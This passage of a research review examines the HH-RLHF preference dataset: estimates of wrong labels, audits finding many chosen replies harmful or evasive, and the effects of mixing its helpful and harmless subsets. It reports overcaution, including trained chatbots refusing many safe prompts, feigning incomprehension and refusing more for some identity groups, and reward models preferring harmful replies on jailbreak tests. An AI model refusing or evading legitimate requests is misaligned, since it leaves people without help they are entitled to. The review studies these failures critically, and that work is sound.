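The highest published estimate, 38.97%, comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF.

Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from individually labelled replies, and their sample count is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs. So they almost certainly split every pair into two samples, labelling the chosen reply good and the rejected reply bad.

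The percentage of flagged samples can therefore overstate how many preference labels are wrong. Suppose both replies to a question are good and the worker correctly picks the slightly better one. A classifier may call both replies good, and Cleanlab may then flag the rejected one, although the comparison is correct. If every pair were like this, Cleanlab could flag half of all samples without a single preference label being wrong.

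Pan and colleagues' results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of samples in three datasets that rate replies individually, but 47.8% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons. The 38.97% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

Cleanlab can still find real errors. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, ran Cleanlab's commercial version on HH-RLHF and found a pair in which someone asks how to make a piñata. The chosen reply only describes what a piñata is, while the rejected reply explains how to make one. They gave no error rate.

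A similar problem affects the 15.11% estimate that *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports for Anthropic's harmless data. The paper's labels mark each conversation as harmful or harmless. Its algorithm compares each label with those of the most similar conversations and flags labels that are inconsistent with them. Human annotators did not fully verify the flagged labels.

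One conversation the method flagged is labeled "harmless", although the assistant explains how to drug someone in a bar. That label is wrong as a description of the conversation, but the same text could be correctly marked "chosen" in a preference pair if the alternative was worse. The method also assumes that similar texts deserve the same label, which fails for preference pairs because their two transcripts are nearly identical and carry opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues' other figure, 12.36%, concerns Anthropic's separate red-team transcripts, which contain no preference pairs.

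### Contradictory labels on similar prompts

If workers prefer a refusal to one request and a dangerous answer to a very similar one, at least one of the two labels is suspect. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched the whole training set for such contradictions. The search works in four steps:

1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
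2. Show a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation with its two replies in random order, and record the probability it gives to the worker's choice.
3. Repeat this with each similar pair placed in front as a worked example, including the choice its worker made, and record how the log-probability changes.
4. Average the 15 changes, compare the result with those of the neighbouring pairs, and flag the pair if it is far from the norm in either direction.

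A large fall means that the model rated the label as plausible until it was given examples of how workers had settled similar cases. A large rise usually means that the model rated the label as very implausible at first, and the examples only partly reversed that rating.

The search flagged 8,500 pairs, or 5.3% of the training set. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had most reduced the probability of its label. Gemini was instructed to report a contradiction only if at least one label was objectively wrong. Pairs in which neither reply was clearly better, or both were poor, did not count. It reported a contradiction in 41% of the comparisons and identified 3,873 flawed records.

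The same search on the test files found a pair in which a person who has been drinking asks whether it is all right to drive. The chosen reply suggests trying it out first, while the rejected one advises against driving if drunk and offers to call a taxi. In a similar pair, someone wants to cheat their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the chosen reply refuses. The first pair probably comes from the harmless subset, judging by its position in the file. A worker who briefly forgot that the task was to click the more harmful reply would have produced this label.

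The 3,873 records are 2.4% of the training set, but this share is a poor estimate of the total because Gemini examined few pairs outside the flagged ones. In the control samples, which are more informative, Gemini found fault with 14.9% of 1,490 randomly drawn training pairs, 19.7% of another 350, and 18.4% of random pairs from the test files. If the training rates hold throughout the training set, between about 24,000 and 32,000 of its labels are wrong.

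Since Gemini had to disregard toss-ups, this is the closest published figure to a rate of clear errors, but it depends heavily on the judge. Song, Watson and colleagues had two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, review the flagged test pairs. The three models reported contradictions in 38%, 35% and 25% of the comparisons, and any two of them agreed on 60% to 68%. Judges reporting contradictions at those rates would agree on 54% to 57% by chance.

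Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test files, at least two of the models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. If requiring agreement reduced the error rate for random pairs in the same proportion, at least two models would confirm errors in about 9% to 12% of the data, and all three in about 3% to 4%.

### Whether the model judges share a bias

Most of these second opinions come from models, which may make the same mistakes. The models' judgments are not independent. GPT-4 checked the ensemble's scores and did the relabelling in *Elephant in the Room*. It also produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset that developers commonly use to train reward models like those on Yeh and colleagues' committee. GPT-4's influence may explain some of the similarity among the ensemble's 25%, the committee's 25.8% and GPT-4's own 27.5%.

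Model judges also have known biases, including one towards longer or better-formatted replies. All eight committee members could disagree with a worker who preferred a short answer, even if the worker had not made a mistake.

Some of the judges were trained on HH-RLHF itself, which could bias the estimates. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' ensemble were, by design, and members of the committee may have been too, since reward models are often trained on a mixture of public datasets. But this overlap would mostly lower the estimates, because a model that has learned the workers' choices, including their habitual mistakes, is more likely to repeat them than to differ from them. The overlap therefore can't easily explain why the judges disagree with so many labels.

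The best evidence against shared bias comes from Yeh and colleagues' human annotators, who disagreed with most of the labels that the whole committee had opposed and could explain why. This supports treating a unanimous vote against a label as a sign that the label is probably wrong. The case for relying on a five-to-three vote is much weaker, because the annotators often rejected both replies or disagreed among themselves when the committee was more evenly split. The sample of 160 pairs is also small, and no one appears to have repeated the exercise on a larger scale.

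Anthropic's researchers disagreed with workers about 37% of the time. The three models that Song, Watson and colleagues evaluated disagreed with the labels in the test files between 35% and 39% of the time. The similar rates suggest that the disagreement is not just a quirk of language models, though the researchers and the models may have disagreed with the workers on different pairs.

There is another reason not to count a label as wrong just because a model disagrees with it. Song, Watson and colleagues found that the three evaluated models still disagreed with the label in 53% to 61% of the flagged test pairs in which Gemini had found no contradiction. On pairs like these, a language model's preference for the other reply is weak evidence that the worker was wrong.

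### Choosing a figure

The right figure depends on what it will be used for. The rate of clear errors is the one to use when deciding how many labels to correct. The human annotations suggest it is at least roughly 3% to 5%, and Gemini's judgements suggest 15% to 20%. The rate of disagreement, which is how often a good judge will differ from the labels, is about 25% to 40% depending on the judge and the subset. Papers that call a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF "wrong" have usually mistaken the rate of disagreement for the rate of error.

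Researchers who rely on one version of the data can estimate its rate of wrong labels with a small audit. Two people could each judge the same 400 randomly drawn pairs, no more than one from any conversation, with the labels hidden and the replies in random order. They should be allowed to answer "both good" or "both bad", and a label should count as wrong only if both people prefer the rejected reply. If the result were 20%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

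## Checking what the harmless comparisons reward

A correct label in the harmless subset can still push a model towards bad behaviour, because "chosen" means only that a worker found the other reply more harmful. Suppose someone asks how to read a flatmate's letters secretly, and one of the two replies explains how to steam open and reseal an envelope. A worker who follows the instructions marks that reply as more harmful, and the other becomes "chosen", however poor it is.

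Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset and sorted chosen replies from the harmless subset into three categories. The chosen reply about the letters could fall into any of them:

| Chosen reply | Audit category | What training on the pair encourages |
|---|---|---|
| "Those letters are private. If something is worrying you, could you ask your flatmate about it?" | Acceptable | Declining, with a reason and an alternative |
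| "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." | Unhelpful | Claiming not to understand |
| "Don't open them. Hold them up to a bright light instead." | Harmful | Helping with a milder version of the plan |

A search for wrong labels probably wouldn't flag any of the three pairs, since the rejected reply is more harmful in each. The reward-model loss can't distinguish the pairs either, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies, the usual first step before DPO, would train the model to suggest the bright light.

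### How evasive replies came to win

A reward model can learn to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones only if it sees pairs in which the explained refusal was chosen. The harmless subset probably has few such pairs. The early model that wrote the replies seldom produced a good refusal. Even when it did, Anthropic asked workers only which reply was more harmful, and two refusals hardly differ in harmfulness. Anthropic also dropped the weakest preferences, which would have removed many of these near-ties.

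The procedure also steered conversations away from good refusals. If one reply declined to discuss the flatmate's letters and the other explained how to steam them open, the conversation continued from the explanation, and the next question might be about which glue would reseal them. Bai and colleagues concluded that their models never learned how to give a sophisticated response to a harmful request beyond the first turn.

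Anthropic's researchers wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". A bare "I can't answer that" is much easier to learn, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests and repeat one sentence. If refusing already counts as the least harmful behaviour, collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't teach the model to do anything better.

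Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models in 2022 behaved accordingly, giving the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues also examined a reward model's scores for one chatbot during training. The chatbot's replies to red-teaming prompts reached the upper tail of the scores for the harmless comparisons, where the reward model had little data. Its replies to helpfulness prompts scored well within the range of the helpful comparisons. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

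Bai and colleagues planned to collect new data by having workers pick the best reply while attacking the model, with clearer instructions to avoid the confusion of their early trials.

### What Anthropic blamed and what it changed

*Constitutional AI* (December 2022) said that Anthropic's assistant was evasive because workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful messages. The assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

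The word "rewarded" needs some care here, because the released comparisons mark an evasive reply as preferred whenever a worker picked the other reply as more harmful. Workers could follow their instructions perfectly and still produce the same data. The problem therefore lies mostly in the question Anthropic asked them, and correcting careless labels would not fix it.

Anthropic's new aim was an assistant that is never evasive. It should still refuse unethical requests, but it should engage with the person and explain the refusal. Anthropic replaced the workers' harmlessness labels with a procedure in two stages, which Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* web page summarises:

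1. A model writes a reply, criticises it and revises it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the original model on the revised replies.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to a prompt, and a model judges which is better. These judgements train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

This addresses both weaknesses in the old comparisons. The revisions can supply explained refusals that the early model rarely wrote unaided, and the judge picks the better reply instead of the more harmful one. In a policy memo, Anthropic reports that the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, based on crowdworkers' comparisons. However, the new procedure did not change the public HH-RLHF dataset, which still contains the workers' original choices.

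### What the audit found in the chosen replies

Chehbouni and colleagues first read 400 conversations to develop their categories. They then annotated a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless subset, labeling each of the 4,200 once. They accepted the workers' ideas of what was harmful and checked only whether the assistant had declined to go along with the attack.

| Category | What it covers | Share of sample | Implied number of training pairs |
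|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% | 5,000 |
| Unhelpful | Nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand, or a request for more information | 44.5% | 18,900 |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% | 18,600 |

The last column applies the shares to all 42,537 training pairs in harmless-base. These figures imply that if someone fine-tunes on every chosen reply in HH-RLHF, about 12% of the examples will be harmful and another 12% will be unhelpful replies to attacks.

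Even the 11.8% overstates how often the data contains a "hostage negotiator", because a safety refusal counts as acceptable without any explanation. Many of the unhelpful replies are failures of a weak model. In one of the audit's examples, a person asks for a list of perverse words and the assistant returns a placeholder that reads "one of the words from the list". This wasn't a deliberate evasion, but the worker's choice still rewards the failure, and a stronger model trained on many such choices may learn to act as though it can't understand.

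The rejected reply is sometimes the better refusal. Kumar and colleagues show a pair in which someone asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected reply politely declines, while the chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" They present the pair as evidence that labels in HH-RLHF measure helpfulness. However, the audit lists the same request among the red-teaming prompts, so the pair probably comes from the harmless subset. By the audit's definitions, the annotator chose an unhelpful reply over an acceptable one.

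In other pairs the worker had no good option. In one, a person posing as a detective with no leads considers framing a homeless man for murder. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead, and the rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". Working independently, the human annotators in a study by Yeh and colleagues also often judged both replies in a harmless pair to be bad.

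#### How far to trust the percentages

Differences between annotators matter more than sampling error, which is about one percentage point for the acceptable share and 1.5 points for the other two. Chehbouni and colleagues annotated 400 conversations a second time and found moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Given how common each category was, that kappa implies that the two annotations matched for about 70% of conversations.

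The paper reports similar totals for the two rounds, with 184 and 183 conversations labelled unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. (The first set adds up to 400 but the second to 413, so at least one figure is a misprint.) The overall shares are therefore much more reliable than the label on any particular conversation. In one conversation, the assistant says it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one annotator found harmful and another acceptable.

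It is also unclear how much the earlier turns influenced the annotators. The paper mostly describes the labeled unit as the conversation, but it also defines the categories by the chosen response alone. In this subset, the earlier assistant turns are the more harmful replies, so an annotator who considered them might mark a conversation as harmful even though it ended with a good refusal. If that happened often, 43.7% overestimates the share of chosen replies that are harmful.

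Chehbouni and colleagues also trained a classifier on their annotations and ran it over the whole harmless subset. It predicted similar shares, but this adds little independent support because the classifier was trained on the same annotators' labels. On validation conversations, it correctly classified 81% of the harmful ones and 79% of the unhelpful ones but only 52% of the acceptable ones, so using it to select good refusals would miss about half of them.

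A small comparison suggests that the categories are not impossibly strict. Chehbouni and colleagues applied them by hand to the harmlessness items in the HHH evaluation, a test set Anthropic built to measure whether models are helpful, honest and harmless. They found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful. With only 58 items, the margin of error on the 62% is about 12 points, but the difference from HH-RLHF is far larger.

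### Trivial prompts and names of groups

Because Anthropic left harm undefined, workers attacked the model in very different ways. In the audit, a clustering algorithm sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters. Several concern crimes such as theft, drug dealing and violence. Others cover insults (including racist ones), sex, pranks and requests for private information, and one contains prompts described in the audit as irrelevant. A training set with no topic labels does not distinguish a request for someone's address from a racist insult, although good replies to the two would be quite different.

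The prompts vary just as much in severity. Some workers asked about bestiality and violent crime, while others asked what the model would write with alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. The pairs have no severity rating, and each counts equally in training.

When a prompt is trivial, like the alphabet-soup question, and neither reply is harmful, the instruction to click the more harmful one has no sensible answer, and the label may depend on which reply seemed slightly odd. If the blander reply is preferred, the pair rewards evasiveness on a question that any assistant should answer. The audit doesn't establish how many such pairs there are. One of the examples listed in its irrelevant cluster is a joke that mocks a Hispanic accent, so the cluster isn't limited to harmless prompts, and an innocent opening may also be the first step of a longer attack.

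Red teaming also affected which groups of people the prompts mention. Chehbouni and colleagues searched both subsets for 50 identity terms from earlier research on bias in toxicity classifiers. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless subset, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpful one. This is predictable when people are asked to provoke offensive language, but it means the data links some groups mainly with attacks.

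From these pairs, a reward model can learn to score evasive replies higher when the prompt mentions Muslims. It can't learn that mentioning Muslims makes a prompt bad, because any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in the loss. To unlearn the preference for evasive replies, it would need ordinary questions about Islam or Muslim people for which workers preferred a direct answer. Those belong in the helpful subset, where such terms are less common.

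When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, the training set shrank by only 4.2%, from 160,800 pairs to 154,076. They link the imbalance to the way models trained on the data refuse safe questions about certain groups.

The two subsets also cover different subjects. Topic modelling found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful subset, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmless subset. The only topic they shared consisted of general words about talking to an assistant. A model could therefore decide whether to answer a question based on its subject rather than on what the person wants. For example, it might treat a question about which wine to serve like one about buying alcohol under age, because the two share much of their vocabulary.

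### Why two automatic checks disagree

Two papers used language models to look for harmful content in HH-RLHF, and their results seem incompatible. In *Elephant in the Room*, GPT-4 marked 903 (39%) of the 2,307 harmless test pairs as toxic. Kumar and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to build a filtered training set and found that 6.6% of chosen replies were unsafe and 87.2% of rejected replies were safe.

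Most of the gap comes from differences in the data. The 39% covers only the harmless subset. In the helpful-base test file, GPT-4 marked 18 of the 2,341 pairs (0.8%) as toxic. Kumar and colleagues started with the 49,388 single-turn pairs from the whole dataset and do not report how many came from each subset. If the harmless subset supplied about 26% of them, as it does in the full training set, and all the helpful replies were safe, then the 6.6% of chosen replies that were unsafe would make up about 25% of the chosen replies in the harmless subset.

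Single-turn pairs should also be milder, because the worker has not yet had a chance to build on a bad reply.

Different definitions of harm explain some of the remaining difference. Kumar and colleagues' policy covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. A tip about holding a flatmate's letters up to the light would probably be safe under that policy, but it would count as harmful in the audit because it helps with the request.

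*Elephant in the Room* defines a toxic pair in two different ways. The main text calls a pair toxic when the chosen reply is toxic, but the prompt told GPT-4 to report a problem only if both replies were "toxic or harmful". If GPT-4 followed the prompt, the 903 pairs exclude any where only the chosen reply was toxic, so at least 39% of the chosen replies were toxic.

The judges also differ. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with human annotators on 200 replies to harmful prompts from safety benchmarks. They disagreed on 14 replies, 13 of which GPT-4o-mini had wrongly labeled safe. It had labeled 100 replies safe in all, so 13% of its "safe" labels were wrong. If the same error rate applied to the single-turn harmless pairs, the 25% estimate would rise to about 34%. But leniency can't be the main explanation, because the same judge labeled 82.2% of the chosen replies unsafe in PKU-SafeRLHF,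 another safety dataset.

With these adjustments, the filter's result roughly matches GPT-4's 39% and the audit's 43.7%. All three are consistent with between a quarter and a half of the chosen replies in the harmless subset being harmful, depending on what counts as harmful.

The 87.2% figure is easy to misread as a sign that most labels are upside down. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the main failure in HH-RLHF and write that the rejected reply is frequently the safer one. Their own counts suggest otherwise. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one, which came to 8.0%. If the filter removed pairs for no other reason, simple subtraction gives the remaining combinations:

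| | Rejected reply safe | Rejected reply unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply safe | 85.4% | 8.0% |
| Chosen reply unsafe | 1.8% | 4.8% |

Both replies are safe in 85.4% of the pairs, so most pairs contain no difference in safety to learn from. This is expected, since the data comes largely from people asking for recipes and travel advice. When the judge rated one reply safe and the other unsafe, the chosen reply was the safe one about 82% of the time. Only 1.8% of all pairs have an unsafe chosen reply and a safe rejected one.

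### Checking a sample before training

None of these checks fully measures what the comparisons reward, because that depends on both the chosen and the rejected reply. The audit categorised only the chosen replies. The filter labelled both, but only as safe or unsafe, so an explained refusal and "I don't understand" would get the same label. How often an evasive reply is preferred to a good refusal remains unknown.

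A user can estimate what the harmless comparisons reward by running a two-person check, like the one for wrong labels, on about 300 harmless pairs. Both people read each prompt for context, then categorise the two final replies separately. Dividing the audit's acceptable category into bare and explained refusals helps, as does adding a category for good answers to harmless questions. Recording whether each pair is single-turn would show whether replies get worse as conversations go on.

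A table of the chosen reply's category against the rejected reply's shows what the comparisons reward. Most users want this data to contain explained refusals that beat harmful answers. When an evasive reply beats an explained refusal, the pair directly trains the model to be evasive. A harmful reply that beats a worse one should never serve as a fine-tuning example. With 300 pairs, a share near 44% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

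## Training on the helpful and harmless subsets together

Merging the two subsets can produce a training set in which the same reply is chosen in one comparison and rejected in another. Suppose someone in the helpfulness task asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. One reply explains how to use a whetstone, and the other is "I can't help with that." The worker picks the explanation, so the refusal becomes the rejected reply. In the harmlessness task, someone asks how to get a knife past the security check at a concert. One reply suggests a hiding place, and the other is again "I can't help with that." The worker marks the first reply as more harmful, so the refusal becomes the chosen reply.

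Both labels are correct, but neither pair records which question the worker was answering, so a reward model has to infer the standard from the prompt. This is easy for these two prompts but harder when a cook asks how to kill a lobster with a knife, because the subject resembles the recipes in the helpful subset while the wording resembles the violent requests in the harmless one.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows what happens when a reward model can't tell such prompts apart. Suppose a share h of them comes from the harmless subset, where the refusal always wins, and the rest from the helpful subset, where it always loses. The loss is then lowest when

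r(refusal) − r(answer) = log(h / (1 − h))

The harmless subset makes up about 26% of the whole training set (h ≈ 0.26), and at that share the refusal scores about one point below the answer. If 80% of the prompts that mention killing come from the harmless subset, the refusal to the cook scores 1.39 points above the answer.

A chatbot trained on these scores would refuse far more than 80% of the time. At the optimum of the objective behind both RLHF and DPO, its odds of refusing are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(score difference / β). With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a difference of 1.39 multiplies the odds by about a million. Real training moves toward that optimum but stops well short of it.

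Much therefore depends on how well a model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model for both subsets may in effect classify the prompt first and then apply the matching standard. They also built a detector that measures how far a model's internal activations for a text are from those for helpful data. At its best, the detector rated a random example from the harmless subset as more unusual than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. When given ten harmful examples, it reached 94% on the largest model and 86% on the smallest. Larger models separate the subsets better, but some overlap remains, and a model can separate them by topic without detecting what is dangerous.

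### Anthropic's mixing experiments

In 2022 Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of the helpful and harmless data. The mixtures ranged from 100% helpful data to 100% harmless data in steps of 10%, and each had 42,000 comparisons.

Reward models trained on only one subset scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score below that means the model applied a rule that the other subset reverses. For example, a model that has learned to favour fuller answers will usually pick a response that suggests a hiding place over one that refuses.

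Mixing the two subsets removed most of this problem, especially in large models. Their accuracy on both subsets stayed nearly flat over a wide range of proportions and fell steeply only when almost all the training data came from one subset. Small models' accuracy had a distinct peak near an even mix, so the exact proportion affected their accuracy more.

Anthropic also kept all the data and changed the weight of the harmless part:

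total loss = helpful loss + λ · harmless loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpful pairs by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. (Bai and colleagues also describe these figures as increases in the error rate, which is consistent only if they are percentage points.) Average accuracy over the two subsets was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at 1. The data for this experiment had about 2.2 helpful comparisons for every harmless one, so a λ of 2 or 3 roughly equalises the influence of the two subsets. For the full public release, the equalising value would be about 2.8.

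Another experiment suggests that the conflict comes from the particular aims of helpfulness and harmlessness, not from mixing tasks. Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on the two subsets plus a dataset of comparisons between summaries, and the models did as well on each part as models trained only on that part.

The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness mattered again when Anthropic trained chatbots. Its early models constantly advised users to seek therapy because they were over-optimised for harmlessness, so Anthropic used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This gave the chatbot more practice at being helpful, but it was only a partial fix because the reward model still scored flat refusals highly. Later models still avoided some questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, one replied that it was just an AI assistant with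 no opinion on such matters.

Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred chatbots trained purely for helpfulness to those also trained for harmlessness. The purely helpful models were also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. However, the combined model did better on prompts from professional writers, where workers preferred its reply to the writer's own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the purely helpful model. Bai and colleagues considered many of those prompts easy.

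### One score for two aims

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see. This includes whether the rater was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, and can include the rater's identity or mood. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that averages the probability that a reply wins against each alternative.

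Suppose a borderline request can get a full answer, a cautious answer that explains the risks, or a refusal. Raters judging helpfulness make 60% of the comparisons and rank them in that order. Raters judging harmlessness make the other 40% and put the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Reply | Wins against full answer | Wins against cautious answer | Wins against refusal | Average |
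|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the full answer to it. Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, a known failure listed in the 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. The outcome also depends on which replies are available. Without the refusal, the full answer would win by 60% to 40%. The cautious answer may well be the best reply in this example, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

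Comparisons also record only which reply a rater preferred, not by how much. If 60% of raters find a set of dangerous instructions slightly more useful than a refusal and 40% find them appalling, the instructions still rank higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the average value of each reply, but that no method can always recover it from comparisons when some of the context is hidden.

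The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be compared. In HH-RLHF, raters only compared two replies to the same prompt, and they answered only one of the two questions for each prompt. The votes therefore mix only across prompts that the reward model treats as similar. Dai and Fleisig, cited in the survey, also object that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write an endless variety of replies. The Borda result is better read as a description of what the loss favours than as a prediction of particular scores.

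To look for hidden context in HH-RLHF, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of plausible scores for each reply instead of a single one. In one version, each reply gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a pair is

−log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, which they call categorical, spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. They then computed r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. The remainder is variation within the scores of single replies, which they attribute to hidden context.

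They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe reply with a harmful one.

| Training data | Ordinary model prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Ordinary model's accuracy on helpful pairs | r², mean and deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
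| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The theory predicts the drop in r² on the combined data. Merging the subsets also lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 4.4 points, and the resulting model scored the harmful reply higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The lower r² for harmless data alone fits Anthropic's decision to let workers define harm for themselves.

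Two details limit the comparison with other work. The model trained only on harmless data scored at chance on helpful pairs, while Anthropic's harmless-only models scored well below chance, and the papers don't explain the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the data as half helpful and half harmless, which fits the base tranche but not the full release, so their exact mixture is unclear.

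A range of scores for each reply allows a more cautious choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked replies by the 1st percentile of each range, which penalises replies that score high by one standard and low by the other. For the categorical model, this cut the share of jailbreaks on which it preferred the harmful reply from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpful pairs. The improvement over the ordinary combined model was smaller, since that model preferred the harmful reply on 25.1% of jailbreaks.

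#### Interference inside the reward model

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict inside the models. They trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpful, harmless or mixed HH-RLHF data. They then identified the neurons with the highest average activation for each aim, and nearly half were the same for both. When they copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpful or a harmless model into a mixed one, the mixed model's scores moved in opposite directions.

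Models trained only on the harmless subset usually preferred refusals, even when the prompt was safe. On pairs from XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, they preferred the refusal in 98.7% of the cases that called for one, but preferred the answer for only 5.8% of safe prompts.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than specialised ones. The loss in helpfulness appears small, with the mixed models averaging 50.3% over the 17 helpfulness tasks and the helpful-only models 51.3%. The mixed models look much worse when judged only on test items that at least one specialised model got right. They got only 57% of these items right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

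Part of that apparent loss comes from tests in which the wrong reply looks more helpful than the right one. On four such adversarial tests, the harmless-only models scored 64% to 74% and the helpful-only models 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova credit harmlessness training with making models more robust to misleading replies. A simpler explanation is that the harmless-only models prefer whichever reply looks less helpful. This is supported by an easy test of ordinary instructions, where they picked the better reply in only 18% of pairs. If this explanation is right, a mixed model loses nothing useful by dropping that preference.

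### Over-refusal in chatbots trained on both subsets

Chehbouni and colleagues tested how the merged data affects chatbots. They started from GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, older models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from HH-RLHF. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpful subset alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without prompts containing any of the audit's 50 identity terms. They followed the usual procedure, training the models to imitate the chosen replies for one epoch and using DPO with β = 0.1 for two.

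They then had each model answer every XSTest prompt 25 times. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to terminate a contract.

| Model | Prompts | Helpful only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe, refused | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| | Safe, refused | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe, refused | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
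| | Safe, refused | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe, refused | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| | Safe, refused | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Adding the harmless subset taught all three models to refuse, and they refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. But GPT-2 still refused a third of the safe prompts. Many of its replies were the kind of evasion that the harmless labels favour. For instance, when asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films, it replied that it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on helpful data alone.

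#### Differences between identity groups

To compare groups, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination. The wording was otherwise the same, so differences in refusals must come from the terms. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". These differences broadly follow how unevenly the terms are spread across the helpful and harmless subsets.

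Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models (by 12 points in GPT-2), but Pythia's refusals of safe prompts did not fall. Chehbouni and colleagues filtered the data to test the link between identity terms and refusal, and they state explicitly that the result is not meant as an improved dataset.

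#### What the experiment can't separate

Chehbouni and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method counts an apology for not understanding as a refusal and misses evasive answers that don't use the listed phrases. The figures therefore mix cautious refusals with apparent failures to understand, which are equally useless to someone asking a safe question but need different remedies.

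The models were small even for 2024, and Anthropic's results suggest that mixing the two subsets harms small models most. So the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave after training on the same data.

The experiment also doesn't establish the cause. It included no model trained on harmless data alone, so it can't separate the effect of adding the harmless subset from the effect of conflict between the two subsets. GPT-2 could even have learned to say "I don't understand" before DPO began, because the first stage of training imitated the chosen replies, many of which are evasive. Testing the models after each stage would show whether it did.

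### Whether the trade-off is inherent

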